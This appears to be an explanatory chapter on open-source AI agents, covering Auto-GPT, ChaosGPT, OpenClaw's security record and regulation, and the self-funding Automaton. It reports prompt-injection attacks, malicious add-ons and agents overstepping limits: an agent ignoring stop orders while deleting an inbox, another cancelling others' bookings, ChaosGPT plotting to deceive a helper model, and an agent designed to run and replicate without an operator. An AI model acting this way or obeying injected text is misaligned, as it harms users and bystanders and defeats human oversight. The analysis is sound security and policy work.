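# Open-Source AI Agents: Who May Publish Them and Who May Run Them

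## Auto-GPT and the parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing and carrying out actions with little human direction. Most agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model cannot carry out actions itself, so developers add ordinary software, called a scaffold or harness, that sends it instructions, reads its reply, performs the action named there and returns the result. Many developers publish their scaffolds as open source, under a licence that lets anyone read, change, run and redistribute the code.

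Auto-GPT was one of the first scaffolds to reach a wide public, and it is simple enough to examine part by part. Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of the video game company Significant Gravitas, put it on the code-hosting site GitHub on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. In his announcement, which DirectIndustry e-Magazine (2023) reproduced, he told people they could now "give the AI whatever task you like". The same magazine cites an interview in which he said human supervision should remain essential.

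### The loop

A user of Auto-GPT typed in a name and a role for the agent and up to five goals. From there the program went round in a cycle. Yang, Yue and He (2023), in *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making*, ran it in a simulated web shop stocked with about 1.2 million products from Amazon, and they printed the text of individual steps. In one run the task was to buy a pink two-pack of hair towel wraps of a certain brand for less than $20. It went roughly like this:

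1. Goal. The scaffold put together a prompt containing the task, the available commands with a few examples of their use, and a record of events so far. By this point a search had already returned a page of towels.
2. Plan. GPT-4 replied in a fixed format, with fields for thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism. The reasoning was that the first towel matched and cost $4.99. The plan was to click on it, check the details and buy.
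3. Choice of tool. A further field in the same reply held a command, "click", and the code of the product.
4. Action. The scaffold read that field and performed the click. GPT-4 only ever produced the text.
5. Observation. The shop returned a new page, and the scaffold copied it into the next prompt.
6. Repeat, until the model issued a command to finish, the steps ran out or somebody stopped the program.

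The researchers had also included a smaller model's suggestion to go back to the search page. GPT-4 rejected it in the criticism field because it had already found the right towel. Auto-GPT needed the written plan to connect one step to the next, because a language model keeps nothing between calls. For longer jobs, Auto-GPT also saved notes in files or a database and loaded the relevant ones back into the prompt, since GPT-4 could take in only a limited amount of text at once.

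By default, the program stopped before every action and waited for the user to approve it, approve a series of actions, give feedback or quit. A setting called continuous mode let it act without waiting. The instructions in Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* advised against this mode because the agent might run forever or "carry out actions you would not usually authorize".

### How it spread and how well it worked

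GitHub users can "star" a project, which works like a bookmark, and "fork" it, which makes an independent copy. The newsletter Changelog Nightly's *lazyrepo, see, segment-anything-eo, Auto-GPT, chains and more!* (2023) listed Auto-GPT at 19,394 stars on 9 April, up from 2,104 in the issue a week earlier. Six days later, Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023) listed it at 67,717 stars and 9,729 forks. Twitter's newly published recommendation algorithm had fewer stars (54,892) but more forks (11,349). On 1 November 2026, Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* listed Auto-GPT at 187,900 stars and 45,900 forks. Stars measure interest, but nobody knows how many of these people ever ran the program, or for how long.

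People who ran Auto-GPT found it expensive, because each step required another paid call to GPT-4. It also tended to repeat subtasks it had already finished, apparently because the record of finishing them had dropped out of the prompt. The developers called it "just an experiment", warned that it might do badly in complex business settings, and asked anyone who saw it do well there to get in touch.

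Yang and colleagues measured this by putting four different models into the same scaffold and giving each 50 shopping tasks. The agent bought exactly the right product 24% of the time with GPT-4, 14% with Anthropic's Claude, and 12% with GPT-3.5, OpenAI's older model. With Vicuna, a model that anyone could download, it scored zero because Vicuna could not keep to the reply format that the scaffold needed. Always buying the first search result scored 6%, and a small model that other researchers had trained specially for the shop scored 22.7%. The sample was small, and the gap between GPT-4 and Claude was only five purchases. But GPT-4 led by more in a second test, on 134 household puzzles in a text game, where it scored 48.5%, Claude and GPT-3.5 around 8%, and Vicuna again zero. In 2023, then, the usefulness of the free scaffold depended largely on the model inside it, and the models good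 enough to run it were closed, meaning that users could reach them only through the provider's own service.

It is less clear that the scaffold improved on GPT-4 alone. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) tested Auto-GPT on questions that are easy for people but take several steps, such as finding the enrolment figure of a particular clinical trial on a government website. People got 92% right. Mialon and colleagues, one of whom worked at AutoGPT, called the program slow and its results disappointing, even on the easiest questions. On that level, though, Auto-GPT scored 15.05% against 9.68% for GPT-4 alone, according to a table in *Eliza* (2025), a paper on a later agent framework. On the middle level, where a person needs roughly five to ten steps, Auto-GPT scored lower than GPT-4, 0.63% against 1.89%, and on the hardest level both scored zero. One plausible reason is that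 an agent working from its own output carries each mistake forward.

The best agent in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) answered 64.8% of GAIA's public questions. Tasks in *AgencyBench* (2026) require an average of 90 tool uses and a million tokens, which are the word fragments that models process. In late 2026, agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

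### ChaosGPT

Within a week of Auto-GPT's release, someone had given it hostile goals and was running it under the name ChaosGPT. According to Know Your Meme, ChaosGPT was a modified copy of Auto-GPT running on OpenAI's official service. Its user ran it in continuous mode and told it to wipe out humanity, take over the world, cause chaos, control people through manipulation and become immortal.

The program printed a justification for each step, as The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* noted. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* described the user's video of the run. The agent began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons and found a news article that mentioned the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear device tested in 1961. It then planned to post about the bomb on Twitter to attract followers interested in such weapons.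 Later it started a helper agent that ran on GPT-3.5 and assigned it more research on weapons. The helper replied that it worked only for peace. ChaosGPT then produced a plan to deceive the helper and tell it to ignore its programming, and when this failed it went back to Google. When Vice published its article, the real-world result was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The video had over 119,000 views in a week, by Know Your Meme's count.

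Nothing came of ChaosGPT because it could do little except search and post. Its failure suggests how limited agents were in April 2023, but it shows little about what a patient criminal might have managed even then, since this was one run, filmed by someone who wanted an audience. Two details remain more relevant. The only refusal came from a model, GPT-3.5, while the scaffold passed along hostile instructions like any others. The person who wrote the scaffold also had no part in the decision to use it this way.

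### What a release may include

A release described as "an agent" seldom contains all five things an agent needs to run. Several parties supplied them for Auto-GPT in 2023.

| Part | What it is | Who supplied it for Auto-GPT | Can the supplier take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that make up the trained model | OpenAI, which kept them on its servers and sold access | Yes, unless the public can download them |
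| Scaffold | The loop, prompts, memory and permissions | Richards and volunteers, for free | No, once others hold copies |
| Tools | Web search, browsing, file handling, plug-ins | Partly the project, partly companies such as Google | Only those that depend on an outside service |
| Credentials | Keys, passwords and accounts that let the agent act in someone's name | The user | Yes, whoever issued them can cancel them |
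| Computing power | The machines that run the model and the scaffold | OpenAI for the model, the user for the rest | Yes if rented, no if owned |

An accident at Anthropic shows that an agent's scaffold can become public without its model. *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had exposed around 500,000 lines of the code behind Claude Code, its agent for programmers. This code was the scaffold, and the model's weights stayed private. Anthropic told Nolan that the leak involved no credentials or customer data. A competitor could study the code to improve its own product, and outsiders could build an open-source version from it, but both would still need a model.

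A release of weights is the opposite case. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, count a model as open when its weights are widely available, even if no code or data comes with them. Whoever downloads the weights must find a scaffold, tools, accounts and hardware elsewhere. An ordinary computer is enough for small models. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) expect misuse of the largest models to come mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and altering them takes a lot of computing power and skill.

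### Publishing, deploying and the points of control

Richards published Auto-GPT. The maker of ChaosGPT deployed it by running a copy with a goal, an OpenAI account and permission to act. A publisher chooses the tools that come with the code, the default permissions, the warnings and the licence, but usually doesn't know how the code is used after that. A deployer chooses the goal and the model, gives the agent access to accounts, pays the bills and decides whether anyone monitors it.

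Significant Gravitas wrote this division into the project's disclaimer. Users "assume all risks", are solely responsible for what they do with the program's output, and agree to cover the developers' costs if their use leads to a claim. These terms are clear between publisher and user, but a stranger whom the agent harms never agreed to them. The disclaimer also cannot settle whether a publisher who ships a reckless default shares the blame. Auto-GPT's default was cautious, though a user could turn it off with a single option at start-up.

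The licence also does little to separate good deployers from bad ones. According to AutoGPT's project page, the original agent is under the MIT licence, which allows use for any purpose, and the company's newer platform is under the Polyform Shield licence, which is meant to stop others from using the code to compete with its owner. A licence could forbid harmful uses, but Kapoor and colleagues observe that such terms in model licences are hard to enforce and that malicious people can ignore them.

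There are five main control points between a model and an action, places where someone can refuse, watch or stop a deployment.

- The model provider. Auto-GPT did nothing without a key from a paid OpenAI account, so OpenAI could in principle watch the traffic and cancel the key. It can also retire a model for everybody. It removed GPT-4 from its developer service on 23 October 2026, and anyone who downloads the 2023 code today has to find another model for it. The provider's difficulty is telling good use from bad: searching software for security flaws, to take an example from Kapoor and colleagues, is ordinary work for the people who defend it.
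- The code host. GitHub can take a project down and so make it harder to find. It cannot reach the copies on people's own disks, and with tens of thousands of forks there is always another one somewhere. A copy of the 2023 version of Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, without a single star, was still online in August 2026.
- Cloud and payment services. A company that rents out computers can close an account, and a card company can block a payment. Websites on which an agent acts have a similar power; Twitter could have suspended ChaosGPT at any time. These firms see an account and what it does, but rarely the goal behind it.
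- The employer. A firm decides what its staff may install and which of the firm's passwords an agent may hold. This can be very effective inside the firm and has no effect outside it.
- The state. It can require a licence, forbid a use, order a company to act and punish people afterwards. Its reach is the widest of the five, but it ends at the border, and the state usually learns of a deployment late.

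The model mostly determines how many of these a deployer has to get past. Someone who pairs a public scaffold with a closed model needs the provider's consent at every step of the loop, because each step is a call to the provider's servers. Someone who uses an open-weight model doesn't need that consent. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where people run such models: on their own machines, on general cloud services, and on services that specialise in hosting models. By default, the model's developer can't see what users are doing in any of the three. A specialised host knows which model is running and could work with the developer on monitoring, but this isn't possible when the model runs on a private machine.

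Releasing weights is also irreversible, as Tse and colleagues stress. A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot withdraw them once they are public. Releasing a scaffold is just as irreversible, but a scaffold does nothing without a model, so a provider that keeps its model closed has some control over how people use scaffolds made by others. With agents that anyone can install, such as OpenClaw, providers keep that control only as long as users choose a closed model.

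### Marginal risk

An agent can be dangerous although its publication made little difference, if people could have got the same thing elsewhere. Kapoor and colleagues built their analysis of open weights around this point. What matters for them is the marginal risk of a release: how much it adds to intentional misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already make possible. As a subtraction:

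*marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without the release, everything else available held fixed*

Kapoor and colleagues turned the idea into six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. Next, the analyst looks for evidence that the release adds to that risk, asks how easily defenders could adapt, and sets out the assumptions behind the answer. The researchers checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. These studies might still have been right about the danger, but on their own they did not show that open models had increased it.

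The marginal risk of open models can differ greatly from one threat to the next. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, since users could adapt a model to a particular person and run it on a phone or laptop. They judged it low for the automated search for software flaws, partly because they knew of no malicious user who had succeeded at it with an open model. Two years later, according to Nolan, Anthropic was describing its closed Opus models as able to find previously unknown flaws on their own, so at least the technical part of the judgement about software flaws needs redoing.

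The subtraction works for a scaffold as well as for weights, but it has an awkward property when there are two parts. The numbers below are invented to illustrate it. Suppose an unskilled attacker tries to break into a computer system, and the chance of success depends on which parts the attacker can get.

| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Without the scaffold | 1% | 10% |
| With the scaffold | 2% | 30% |

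If the model is already available, publishing the scaffold raises the attacker's chance from 10% to 30%, an increase of 20 points. If the scaffold is already available, releasing the model raises it from 2% to 30%, an increase of 28 points. Adding these increases gives 48 points, which overstates the combined effect, since the two parts together raise the chance only from 1% to 30%, or 29 points. Adding the effects of each part alone understates it, giving only 10 points, 1 from the scaffold and 9 from the model. The remaining 19 points can't be assigned to either part because they exist only when both are present.

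The best-known convention for splitting them, the Shapley value from game theory, averages a part's contribution over every order in which the parts could have appeared. Here the scaffold gets the average of 1 and 20, which is 10.5 points, and the model gets the average of 9 and 28, which is 18.5, for a total of 29. That might be a fair way to share blame, but it doesn't help someone decide whether to publish the scaffold when the model is already out. The relevant figure for that decision is the 20 points the scaffold would add to the existing model, whichever rule is used to share blame.

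The figure does change if there are substitutes. Suppose a rival scaffold is already public and gives the attacker 27% with the same model. The new scaffold then adds only 3 points, although it is as capable as before. Close substitutes are common in practice. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% on GAIA in one scaffold and 49.7% in another, though the measurements on ARTEMIS, a scaffold for security testing, are more relevant to attacks. The issue of Changelog Nightly that listed Auto-GPT on 9 April 2023 also listed LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, and Microsoft's JARVIS, which connected language models to other AI models. Given these alternatives and its GAIA scores, Auto-GPT's marginal risk in the spring of 2023 was probably close to zero.

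Small differences can still add up. If ten successive scaffolds each add 3 percentage points to the chance of success, it rises from 27% to 57%, yet each publisher can truthfully report a marginal risk of 3 points. Whether anyone notices the total increase depends on the choice of baseline. Kapoor and colleagues allow for several baselines, including a restricted release of the same model through the developer's service, but they warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe, because its safeguards fail too.

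The risk also depends on how many people attempt the attack, not just on the chance that each attempt succeeds. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt it with the rival scaffold and 270 succeed. At a 30% success rate, the new scaffold would raise that to 300, or to 450 if it is also easier to install and attracts another 500 attackers. But if defenders use the same code to find their own weak spots first and push the success rate down to 25%, 1,000 attempts would give 250 break-ins, and the release would have lowered the risk. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that even a correct figure would not be enough to decide whether to publish, because their framework has no way to weigh the risk against the benefits of a release or the downsides of withholding it.

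## OpenClaw: a general-purpose agent anyone can install

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu et al., 2026), which classifies agent platforms and uses OpenClaw as its main case, credits it with opening agents to non-technical people for the first time. OpenClaw therefore shows what happens when a scaffold reaches millions of people, many of whom can't judge its settings.

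### From weekend project to foundation

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who had earlier founded a PDF software company, released the program on 24 November 2025. He called it Clawdbot after Claude, the Anthropic model it first ran on. Anthropic raised trademark concerns, so he renamed it Moltbot on 27 January 2026. Less than three days later, he renamed it OpenClaw. Li and colleagues date the last change to 29 January. It appears in the code history published by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) at 3:15 a.m. on 30 January in central Europe, when it was still 29 January in the United States. OpenClaw also worked with other companies' models and came with ClawHub, a marketplace for add-ons called skills.

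According to Li and colleagues, OpenClaw gained 60,000 GitHub stars in the four days to 2 February. On 3 March it had 250,829 and overtook React, a toolkit for building websites, as the most-starred software project on the site. A second wave of growth came from China, where people called running an agent "raising lobsters", after the project's mascot. By 26 August OpenClaw had about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

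Figures for actual use are rougher. Li and colleagues report more than 3 million monthly users in late April. Some months later, when the project announced its foundation, it mentioned 4.5 million "new claws" a week. That figure probably counts agents rather than people, since one person can start many.

On 15 February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that he had been losing up to $10,000 a month on the server. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had also approached him, but he chose OpenAI for access to its "latest toys". The same day, Willison noted Steinberger's plan to hand OpenClaw to an independent foundation.

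The OpenClaw Foundation is now a US non-profit with paid staff. According to OpenClaw's announcement, the University of Michigan is its largest donor and OpenAI is another major one. The code stays under the MIT licence, and Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones". He also leads a team inside OpenAI called Claw Labs, so the person with the most say over the project works for a company that sells models to its users. OpenAI has promised to keep OpenClaw open and independent, and if it broke that promise, the licence would let others continue the project from a fork. Microsoft also has a stake in OpenClaw because it built its workplace agent, Scout, on it. Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, became a sponsor in September, according to *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation* (Watt, 2026).

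### What the program can reach

OpenClaw works in the same kind of loop as Auto-GPT, but it stays on in the background and has much wider access. Li and colleagues examined the March 2026 version. It ran with all the privileges of the user's account, so it could open any file the user could, run commands, install software and send messages through any service the user had connected. It kept its long-term memory in plain text files, which it reread at every start, and it stored passwords and access keys unencrypted. By default, it could take an unlimited number of steps.

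The program asked for approval before certain actions, such as running a command or deleting a file. But users could tell it to always allow a type of action, and Microsoft's security assessment, which Li and colleagues cite, found that most users did. Auto-GPT's developers had warned against running without approvals, but this became the normal way to use OpenClaw.

The user also chooses the model. It can run on the same machine or through a provider such as Anthropic, which has limited how its customers use Claude with OpenClaw.

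The danger security researchers mention most often is what Willison named the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. As Krebs on Security (2026) explains it, an agent is open to data theft if it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The risk arises because language models receive the user's orders and the material they are working on in the same stream of text, and nothing reliably marks which is which. In an attack called prompt injection, a stranger might send the user an email that tells the agent to find a confidential file and forward it. When the user asks the agent to summarise the morning's email, the model may treat the stranger's text as an order.

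Removing any one of the three stops the theft. An agent without private data has nothing to leak, one that reads only what its owner wrote never reads the stranger's sentence, and one with no outward channel can't send the file. But an email assistant needs all three, because the inbox is private, anyone can write to it, and the assistant has to send replies. According to Krebs on Security, OpenClaw is most useful when it has complete access to the user's digital life.

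The trifecta also covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete files doesn't need an outward channel, and one that gets the agent to write to its memory files can have effects that survive a restart.

### Documented harms

Many users made their agents reachable from the internet, often by accident. OpenClaw's control page accepts connections only from the user's own machine by default, but a mistake in a cloud set-up can open it to everyone. Jamieson O'Reilly, a professional security tester, wrote on Twitter that a quick search had turned up hundreds of exposed control pages. According to Krebs on Security, an intruder could read every password and key the agent used, read months of private messages, and change what the owner saw.

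Later counts were far higher. Li and colleagues cite reports from late March of more than 500,000 installations reachable from the internet, of which over 15,000, or about 3%, were vulnerable to a known method of taking control. Clawspiral's *Four Critical OpenClaw Vulnerabilities Patched, 245,000 Servers Were Exposed* (2026) reports about 245,000 servers exposed to a set of flaws that the security firm Cyera disclosed in April. These figures come from scans with different criteria, and none counts break-ins. The 15,000 figure is probably the best guide to how many owners were in immediate danger.

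ClawHub, the market for add-ons called skills, had a different weakness. Anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there. In early February, the security firm Koi Security found that 341 of its 2,857 skills, about 12%, were malicious. Researchers called the campaign ClawHavoc. Later reports raised the total to 1,184 as the search widened and the market grew. Li and colleagues describe skills that showed a fake error message to trick users into installing software that steals browser passwords and cryptocurrency. One skill that looked like a weather assistant stole access keys. These figures count malicious skills and don't show how many people lost anything.

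Some of the harm involved no attacker. In late February, OpenClaw began deleting the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, even though she had told it to confirm before acting. It kept going when she sent orders to stop from her phone, and she had to run to the computer. A model can lose track of an instruction like hers, whereas a rule in the scaffold that blocked deletion without approval would have applied regardless of the model's output. Another user gave the agent access to iMessage and reported that it sent hundreds of unsolicited messages, according to The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns*.

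In other cases the person who suffered had never installed OpenClaw:

- Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the charting library matplotlib, closed a code contribution from an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw. The agent answered with a link to a blog post it had written, which accused him of prejudice. Willison took this as a sign of how autonomous it was, though outsiders can't easily check how much its owner had directed it.
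- An attacker hid an instruction in the title of a problem report for Cline, an AI coding assistant. An automated Claude session that sorted these reports acted on it, and after exploiting several more weaknesses the attacker got a malicious package into an official update. Krebs on Security reported that thousands of machines ended up with OpenClaw installed, with full access and without their owners' consent.
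- In tests by the security firm Aikido, an OpenClaw agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 broke a gym's seven-day booking limit in nine of ten runs. In two runs it cancelled another member's booking, as The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit, Cancels Other Users' Reservations* (2026) reported.

### Who bears the harm

| Case | The person who installed it | Other people |
|---|---|---|
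| Exposed control page | Loses passwords, files and control of the agent | Contacts whose messages an intruder can read or who receive forged ones |
| Malicious skill | Loses passwords or money | An employer, if the machine held work accounts |
| Deleted inbox | Loses the email | Few or none |
| Unsolicited messages | Embarrassment | Everyone who received them |
| Attack on the matplotlib volunteer | Little or nothing | The volunteer |
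| Cancelled gym booking (test) | Gets a place | The member who loses one |
| Cline update | Nobody chose to install it | The owners of thousands of machines |

When the installer bears the loss, the argument for restriction depends mainly on whether they understood the risk. An adult who knows that an agent might delete their inbox can reasonably decide to take that chance. Clear warnings and cautious defaults address much of the problem, and a ban would take the tool away from people who use it carefully. The case against a ban is weaker, however, because OpenClaw became popular among people who are unlikely to know what an exposed control page is.

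The people in the right-hand column had no such choice. In the gym case, the deployer even gains from the agent's misbehaviour and has little reason to stop it. This is a much stronger reason for outside rules, but they would have to address what deployers let their agents do, since a ban on office installations, for example, wouldn't have helped Shambaugh.

When an employee connects a work account to OpenClaw, the employee gets the convenience but the organisation carries most of the risk, so it is not surprising that employers and governments acted first.

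### Restrictions in China and South Korea

| Measure | Whom it covered | Ban or warning |
|---|---|---|
| Notice from China's National Vulnerability Database, early February 2026 | Anyone running OpenClaw | Warning about badly configured installations |
| Internal notices in China, March 2026 | State agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks | A ban on office devices in some notices, prior approval in others |
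| Guidelines from the same database, March 2026 | Users in general | Advice on safe use |
| Statement by China's central bank, March 2026 | AI in the financial sector generally | Call for caution |
| Rules at Kakao, Naver and Karrot in South Korea | Their own networks and work devices | Restricted or blocked, by the employer |

The March notices were never published. Unnamed people described them to reporters, and The Online Citizen got no answer from the two Chinese government bodies it asked. By these accounts, the notices differed a good deal. Several agencies told staff to report existing installations so they could be checked and possibly removed. Some notices also covered personal phones on company networks, and one person said the ban applied even to relatives of military personnel.

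The guidelines from the industry ministry's database were more technical. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* reports that they recommended running only the latest official version, granting as few permissions as possible and keeping the program off the open internet. They also listed practices to avoid, such as running it from an administrator account or turning off its logs. This advice addresses the documented harms well, but it was not binding, and private citizens in China remained free to install OpenClaw.

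Many people in China installed OpenClaw, and local governments encouraged its use. Nearly a thousand people reportedly queued at Tencent's headquarters in Shenzhen to have engineers install it for free. The city's Longgang district proposed subsidies of up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for applications built on OpenClaw. The Online Citizen reported that districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi were offering packages of up to $720,000, with free housing and offices. Meanwhile, sellers on a resale site were charging about 299 yuan ($44) to remove the program.

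The subsidies and the notices had different aims, though they look contradictory. The notices were meant to protect the state's own data, while the districts wanted new companies. A draft subsidy from one district is also weak evidence of what Beijing thought of the technology.

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and MiniMax launched compatible tools. A domestic version gives the authorities a company they can instruct, which a foreign open-source project does not, but it isn't necessarily safer for the user. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes how Wang and colleagues tested OpenClaw and five related frameworks, including KimiClaw and MaxClaw, with various models. All six had significant security weaknesses and were far riskier than the same models used without an agent.

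In South Korea, the restrictions came from private employers. Kakao, which runs the country's main messaging app, told staff that it was restricting OpenClaw on its network and work devices to protect "the company's information assets", according to Open Source For You's *China And South Korea Restrict OpenClaw Over Data And Cyber Risks*. The search company Naver and the second-hand marketplace Karrot took similar steps. The restrictions didn't cover an employee's own laptop at home, so they weren't enough to protect a firm's data if that laptop could log in to the firm's systems.

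### The project's own safeguards

OpenClaw's security design is based on having one trusted person per agent. Anyone who can give the agent orders can use all of its access, and the maintainers treat this as intended behaviour. They advise groups to run separate agents with separate credentials and to turn on sandboxing, which confines a program to a limited part of the machine.

In May 2026 OpenClaw set out its main changes on its blog, with unusually frank notes on their limits:

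- Approvals. Users faced so many requests that they stopped reading them and switched approvals off. The program now looks inside a command that contains other commands, so that a harmless-looking wrapper can't hide a deletion. The developers were also experimenting with approvals that depend on the task, to ask less often and only when it matters.
- Files. A shared library keeps plug-ins, which extend the program, from writing outside their own folder by mistake. It is no sandbox, and a plug-in with permission to run any command can still do so.
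- Network traffic. Users can send the agent's traffic through a filter that blocks chosen destinations. Some kinds of connection, and other programs that the agent starts, can bypass it.
- Add-ons. ClawHub scans what people publish and can block a malicious release. People can still install add-ons from elsewhere, where these checks may not apply.

In one month, the ClawHub team closed more than 700 moderation cases, about 460 of them appeals from authors whose work the scanner had wrongly flagged. Tighter limits on files also drew complaints from users. Steinberger told GitHub that it is hard to balance convenience against a default that is "safe enough".

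Version 2.0, released in August, suggests how the project struck that balance. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists changes to nearly every part of the program, including security. Installation became easier and left the complicated settings for later. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that the release added a sandbox for untrusted code, which was off by default, and a store for passwords and keys, which did not encrypt them on disk. The release also let several people share an agent, which is compatible with the one-person rule only if they all trust each other with everything the agent can reach. By October, the documentation for OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026) had a guide to team set-up alongside the one for a personal assistant.

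Defaults matter because most people never change them, and those who do often remove a restriction. In *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and caused serious failures. Steinberger objected that they had switched off the guardrails and given the agents broad access, so the results did not describe what users get at installation. This is a fair point about the paper, but if Microsoft is right that most users approve whole types of action in advance, many real installations were closer to the researchers' set-up than to the default.

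### NVIDIA's NemoClaw

The chipmaker NVIDIA offers NemoClaw, a package for people who want to keep everything on their own hardware. A single command installs OpenClaw, NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models, and OpenShell, an environment meant to confine the agent. No outside company then handles the user's data or monitors the agent, so protection has to come from the package itself.

In August researchers at Cyera found a security flaw in NemoClaw, which had set up Ollama, the program that runs the model, to accept connections from outside the machine. Waqas (2026), in *NVIDIA NemoClaw Flaw Lets Malicious Websites Hijack OpenClaw AI Agents*, reported that a malicious website could use this to plant lasting instructions in an agent by altering the template that turns OpenClaw's messages into input for the model. Neither the user nor the agent would notice the addition. On 25 August macOS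 and Linux had fixes but Windows did not yet, according to ClawBeat's *Finding Nemo(Claw)* (2026). Updating fixes the flaw but doesn't necessarily remove instructions already planted.

One of the four flaws that Cyera disclosed in April let an attacker write files outside the OpenShell sandbox. Clawspiral gives its severity as 9.6 out of 10. The maintainers have since patched it.

### Did openness make OpenClaw safer?

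In *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on OpenClaw's blog, Steinberger argues that "being open is why we got safer quickly". Between 10 January and 30 April the project received 1,309 reports of security flaws. The maintainers published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. They published only 14 of the 109 reports labelled critical.

Outsiders found real faults by reading the code. The project had disclosed 73 flaws by about mid-February. AISLE, a company that sells automated security testing, used its AI system to find 15 of them and help fix them within a couple of weeks. Companies that build on OpenClaw also had a reason to repair it. Tencent supplied full-time maintainers and NVIDIA contributed engineers, which they probably wouldn't have done for a rival's closed product.

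The volume of reports was also a burden. More than half were invalid, and each one still took up somebody's time. AISLE itself observed that very few people were auditing the code although millions were running it, so popularity had not brought scrutiny in proportion. (AISLE has an interest in this observation, since auditing is what it sells.)

In a later audit under a programme run by OpenAI, the security firm Trail of Bits confirmed 24 flaws in OpenClaw: 2 of high severity, 16 medium, 6 low and none critical. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reported in September that the project had fixed everything that needed action. The absence of critical flaws is encouraging after several in the spring. But one recurring problem was that what the program did could differ from what it had checked. Li and colleagues had described the same type of fault in the March version, in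 which a user could approve one command and the program could run another. The maintainers were evidently fixing individual bugs faster than they were removing the underlying pattern.

None of this shows that a closed agent would have done worse. A company can hire Trail of Bits without publishing its code, and there is no comparable count of flaws for a closed agent with the same access and number of users. Attackers can read open code too, and a published fix can show them a flaw that remains in every copy not yet updated. A closed service can update all its users at once, but OpenClaw's maintainers can't do that for 81,000 forks or for installations their owners have forgotten.

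Openness probably sped up the discovery of faults and, in some cases, their repair. The evidence that it protected users sooner is much weaker, because protection depends on how quickly users install the fixes. In the case of ClawHavoc, Koi Security could examine the skills because they were public, but the attackers got in because ClawHub let almost anyone publish skills, and an open-source program doesn't need a marketplace run that way.

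## Automaton: an agent released to run without an operator

Automaton is an open-source agent designed to earn enough money to pay for its own computing. It can rewrite its own code and start copies of itself. Sigil Wen, the founder of Conway Research, announced it on X on 17 February 2026, according to CryptoRank. On the project page, Conway Research promises an agent with "No human operator required", whereas OpenClaw's design assumes one trusted person who gives the orders.

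### How it works

A user downloads the code and runs it. The rest goes roughly like this:

1. Wallet. The program creates a wallet on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that thousands of computers keep jointly. A wallet is essentially a secret key, and whoever holds the key can spend the money. No bank checks anyone's identity.
2. Starting prompt. The user enters a name for the agent, a "genesis prompt" with its first instructions, and an address that records the user as its creator.
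3. Servers and models. The agent signs in with its wallet to Conway Cloud, a service where it can rent servers, register web domains and call models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.
4. Payment. It pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrency tied to the value of the dollar, through a standard called x402. A server answers a request with a price, the agent's software sends the money, and the server delivers.
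5. Loop. The agent then works in the same kind of loop as Auto-GPT, except that each prompt also includes its balance. A separate timer keeps checking the balance while the loop sleeps.

The balance also changes how the agent runs. When money is short, the software switches to a cheaper model and drops less important tasks. When the balance is critically low, the agent looks for "any path to revenue", and it stops at zero. An agent that does well can copy itself by renting another server, putting money in a new wallet, writing a genesis prompt for the copy and letting it run.

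The agent can edit its own code while running. The software logs each change, limits how often changes can be made, and protects a file of three laws that every copy inherits. The first law forbids harming people, including financially, and takes priority over the agent's survival. The second allows only honest work. The third forbids deception but frees the agent from any duty to obey strangers.

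Peaster and Christopher (2026) observed in *The Fight for Web4* that none of the components was new. Conway Research combined existing wallets, payments and timers under the single rule that the agent must earn enough to cover its running costs or stop.

### The people it depends on

It is true that nobody has to approve an Automaton's individual steps. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the two fields, warns against confusing this with independence. A wallet lets a program pay without asking anyone, and whoever runs its model or servers can still shut it down. An Automaton in early 2026 depended on quite a few people and companies:

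| What the agent needs | Who supplies it | If they stop |
|---|---|---|
| A start and a goal | The user | There is no agent |
| Its first money | The user, who has a command for adding funds | The agent stops at zero |
| Servers | Conway Cloud | It must find another host |
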